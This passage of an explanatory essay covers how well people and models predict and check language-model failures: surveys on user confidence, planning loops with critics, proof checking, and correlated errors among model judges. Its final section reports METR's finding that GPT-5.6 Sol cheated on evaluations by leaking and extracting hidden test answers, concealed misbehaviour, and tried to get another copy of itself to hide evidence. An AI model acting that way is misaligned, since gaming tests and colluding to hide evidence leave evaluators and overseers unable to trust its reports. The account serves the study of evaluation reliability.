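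Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two models. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After trying model A, they correctly conclude that it can only do arithmetic. After seeing model B solve some arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions, they wrongly assume it can also do single-variable calculus.

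| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions it can answer | 100 | 100 |
| Single-variable calculus questions it can answer | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus questions it can answer | 0 | 100 |
| Score on all 300 questions (%) | 33 | 67 |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers among those questions (%) | 100 | 67 |

Model B is at least as good as model A on every question, yet a third of the answers its user receives are wrong, while none of model A's are. Whether model B's user is worse off depends on how harmful mistakes are. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts c, model A's total is 100 and model B's is 200 − 100c. Model B is better when c is less than 1. If c is 5, its total is −300. A user who knew about the gap could avoid asking model B about single-variable calculus and gain 200 from its other answers.

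Vafa and colleagues also prove that a weaker model can do better in use than one that is at least as good on every question. There is always some way of choosing questions that produces this result, provided that neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions that way, so the researchers ran a survey.

Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and moral philosophy. People didn't change their estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers used a program to pick pairs more likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 responses and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people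 would revise their estimates.

They then used BERT to simulate people's expectations of eight models and compared those expectations with the models' real answers. The score gives extra weight to wrong answers according to how cautious the user is. A user who loses α from a wrong answer and gains 1 from a right one should use the model only if

b ≥ α / (1 + α)

so a user who requires 99 per cent confidence is one for whom a mistake costs 99 times what a right answer gains. The table shows four of the eight models, and higher scores are better.

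| Model | 50% confidence required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a right answer, and the worst when the penalty was 99 times the reward. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In one example, the largest Llama-2 model worked out which position a footballer ended up playing after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

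The evidence for the reversal is weak. At the 99 per cent setting, all eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs. The score there depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong, which averages a little over 60 per cent for every model. A user who insisted on 99 per cent confidence would seldom have used any of these models. The calculus example shows that a better model can serve its user worse, but the survey doesn't establish how often that happens.

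### Whether people now predict failures better

People have had much more practice with language models since 2024, but there is only weak evidence that people have become better at predicting the models' failures. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar habit in a February 2025 version of their study. When participants predicted ChatGPT's results, they relied on how hard each problem was for people, though only about half as strongly as when predicting another person's. They also lost more confidence in the model when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

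In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and learned the result each time. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. At the end, participants had to assign ten problems of each kind. Giving people the easy ones and the AI the hard ones would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

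When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 per cent of participants gave it everything and 55 per cent chose the best division. When the researchers presented the same system as a "black box", those figures were 15 and 73 per cent. Each group had fewer than 60 participants, but the result suggests that making a system seem human encourages people to judge it as they would a person.

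The same habit can make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot, most of whose answers are very useful. The answers they showed were all equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. Of the parents who saw the less human mistakes, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more human ones.

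Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result in their 2026 experiment but didn't find it. They had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.23 after mistakes on easy diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

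The number of mistakes affected bids less than it should have. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would value each attempt at $0.45 after one mistake in ten and $0.25 after five. The average bids were $0.27 and $0.21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their instructions rather than the tool. The experiment measured how much people were willing to rely on the tool, not whether they could predict which diagrams it would get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux used a model from 2022. Neither study therefore shows how well people predict the failures of today's best models.

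*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

A user could ask the model whether it can do the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its chances of success. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, especially Claude models, became much less so. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about 100 unproved mathematical conjectures. The model greatly overestimated how many it could resolve, but it was fairly good at ranking them from more to less promising. A model's confidence can therefore help a user decide which problems to try first, but the user still needs to check the answers.

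### Proposing, checking and trying again

If a sound check exists, a user doesn't need to know how a model reached its answer. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this principle. A language model proposes a plan, and one or more programs called critics check it. If a critic finds a fault, another program turns the criticism into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan.

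If the model proposed the faulty plan "drive, load, unload" for the Paris to London task, VAL would reject it. The new prompt could say only that the plan failed, name one fault, or list every fault. Some critics can also suggest a repair.

At the beginning, people help write the description of the actions and the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep them out of the loop itself, because reviewing every attempt would take too much of their time, and a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer. The researchers compare this second problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner.

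The loop can't return a plan that VAL rejects, however poor the model is. It can fail to return any plan. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that such a loop produced valid plans for 82 per cent of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, and for 70 per cent of tasks in a domain about deliveries. If each attempt had independently succeeded a third of the time, as GPT-4's single attempts at Blocksworld did, 15 attempts would have solved

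1 − (2/3)^15 ≈ 99.8%

of the Blocksworld tasks. The real figure is lower, probably because some tasks were much harder for the model than others and it kept failing them. After the researchers renamed the actions and facts, the loop solved only about 10 per cent, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

In one study, GPT-4 could not reliably check its own answers. Researchers asked it to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. A program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once, but GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and went on to produce a wrong one. Newer models are probably better critics, but their approval still doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

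The comparison with classical planners showed that newer models have made the claim in the paper's title out of date. These models also make the loop more useful because they propose valid plans more often. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining the flexibility of language models with the guarantees of formal methods.

Mathematicians can check proofs in a similar way. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes both the theorem and its proof in an exact language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, the proof might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and then show that

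2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

A proof-checking program confirms an arithmetic step from the rules of arithmetic, whether a student or a network wrote it. A proof may be thousands of lines long and follow a route that no mathematician would have chosen, but the reader needs to trust only the checking program and the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

But a person still needs to read the statement carefully. No whole number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so any claim about such numbers counts as true, and the program will accept a valid but useless proof of it. VAL has the same weakness when the description of a task doesn't match the real situation.

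### When checking costs as much as doing

Whether a check makes delegation worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose a task takes a person D minutes, a model gets it right with probability p, and a reliable check takes C minutes. If the person does the task themselves whenever the model fails, the average time is

C + (1 − p) D

Suppose a task takes time D to do yourself, checking the model's answer takes time C, and the model is right with probability p. If you check every answer and redo the task yourself when the answer is wrong, the average time is C + (1 − p)D. This is less than D only when C is less than pD. If the task takes an hour and the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the average is 17 minutes with a five-minute check and 62 minutes with a 50-minute check, which is longer than doing the work without the model.

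Plans and formal proofs are easy to check because someone has already written an exact description of what counts as correct. A completed sudoku is also easy to check, taking minutes to check and perhaps an hour to solve. A summary of twenty reports is hard to check because you have to read the reports to find out whether it left out something important. Kambhampati and colleagues note that tasks such as writing an essay have no formal standard, so it is hard even to tell whether criticism has improved the result.

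Some properties of an answer can be easier to check than others. VAL can quickly confirm that a delivery plan works, but confirming that no shorter plan exists may take as much searching as finding the plan.

For large tasks, checking a random sample is a good way to estimate how often a model goes wrong, but it is much less useful when a single mistake would be serious. If a model copies 1,000 entries into a database and makes 10 mistakes, someone who checks 50 random entries has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of them. Checking 300 finds at least one about 97 per cent of the time, but will probably miss most of the 10.

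### Models that make the same mistakes

If no program can check an answer and people don't have time to, a second model can review it, or several models can vote. Voting on each move worked for the million-move Tower of Hanoi because wrong answers were rare and seldom won the vote. Voting works less well if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more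 often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades answers by comparing them with its own overrates weaker models, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. It also marks down stronger models when they are right and it is wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect with newer models. Each model had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted answers. They summarised a group of n judges by an effective number

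n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the effective number is n. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, ρ is 1 and the whole group counts as one judge.

| Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
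| Three Gemini models | 87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| The five open models and all six others | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

The three leading models come from three different companies, yet they made the same error together at 7.7 times the rate that independent errors would produce. At a correlation of 0.56, adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the effective number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. To see what this means for a reviewer, take two judges who are each wrong 8 per cent of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

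p² + ρ p(1 − p) = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore miss about six in ten of the first one's mistakes.

The vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than their average. On a second set of examples, about safety, it was less accurate (68 per cent, compared with an average of 71). The effective number doesn't predict which group's vote will be most accurate. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent but also more frequent, and on the first set the larger group did worse than the three leading models alone.

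Some of the judges' apparent shared errors may come from mistakes in the trusted answers. If 3 per cent of those answers were wrong, three good judges would all appear to make the same mistake on those examples, which could account for more than half of the 4.8 per cent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the trusted answers hardly changed the correlation, but they report this test for the small open models, which are wrong so often that a few extra mistakes make little difference.

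Models also share errors outside this kind of test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a user would need a set of trusted answers to know which model was best. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of automated judge. The study could not establish whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the people who set the standard.

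A difference in method helps with checking, because a reviewer who reaches answers in another way is more likely to catch a mistake. Anthis and colleagues point out that a system with the same knowledge and abilities as its user would add little to what the user could do alone. A network's unfamiliar methods make its failures hard to predict, but they may also make a person a better reviewer of its work than another network would be, if the person has the time and skill to check it.

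### Passing the check without doing the task

A system can also pass a check without doing the work. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists and tests it on twenty lists. A program that stores the twenty sorted lists will pass, just as the memorised table passes every test of two-digit sums. A model that finds the test lists can write such a program specifically to pass the test.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, which is the length of software task that the OpenAI model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected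 cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts the cheating | Horizon at 50% success (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and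 the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR says its instructions to the model may have affected how often the model cheated, so the rate could differ in ordinary use. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

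A proof checker leaves much less room for cheating than a set of software tests does. It examines every step of the proof against the full statement of the theorem, whereas testing a sorting program on twenty lists covers only a sample of the inputs it should handle. When a check covers only a sample, someone also has to look at how the model got its result, which is harder if the model conceals what it did. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's own records included an attempt by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. It would not necessarily be reassured if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection, and tests before release could not rule that out.
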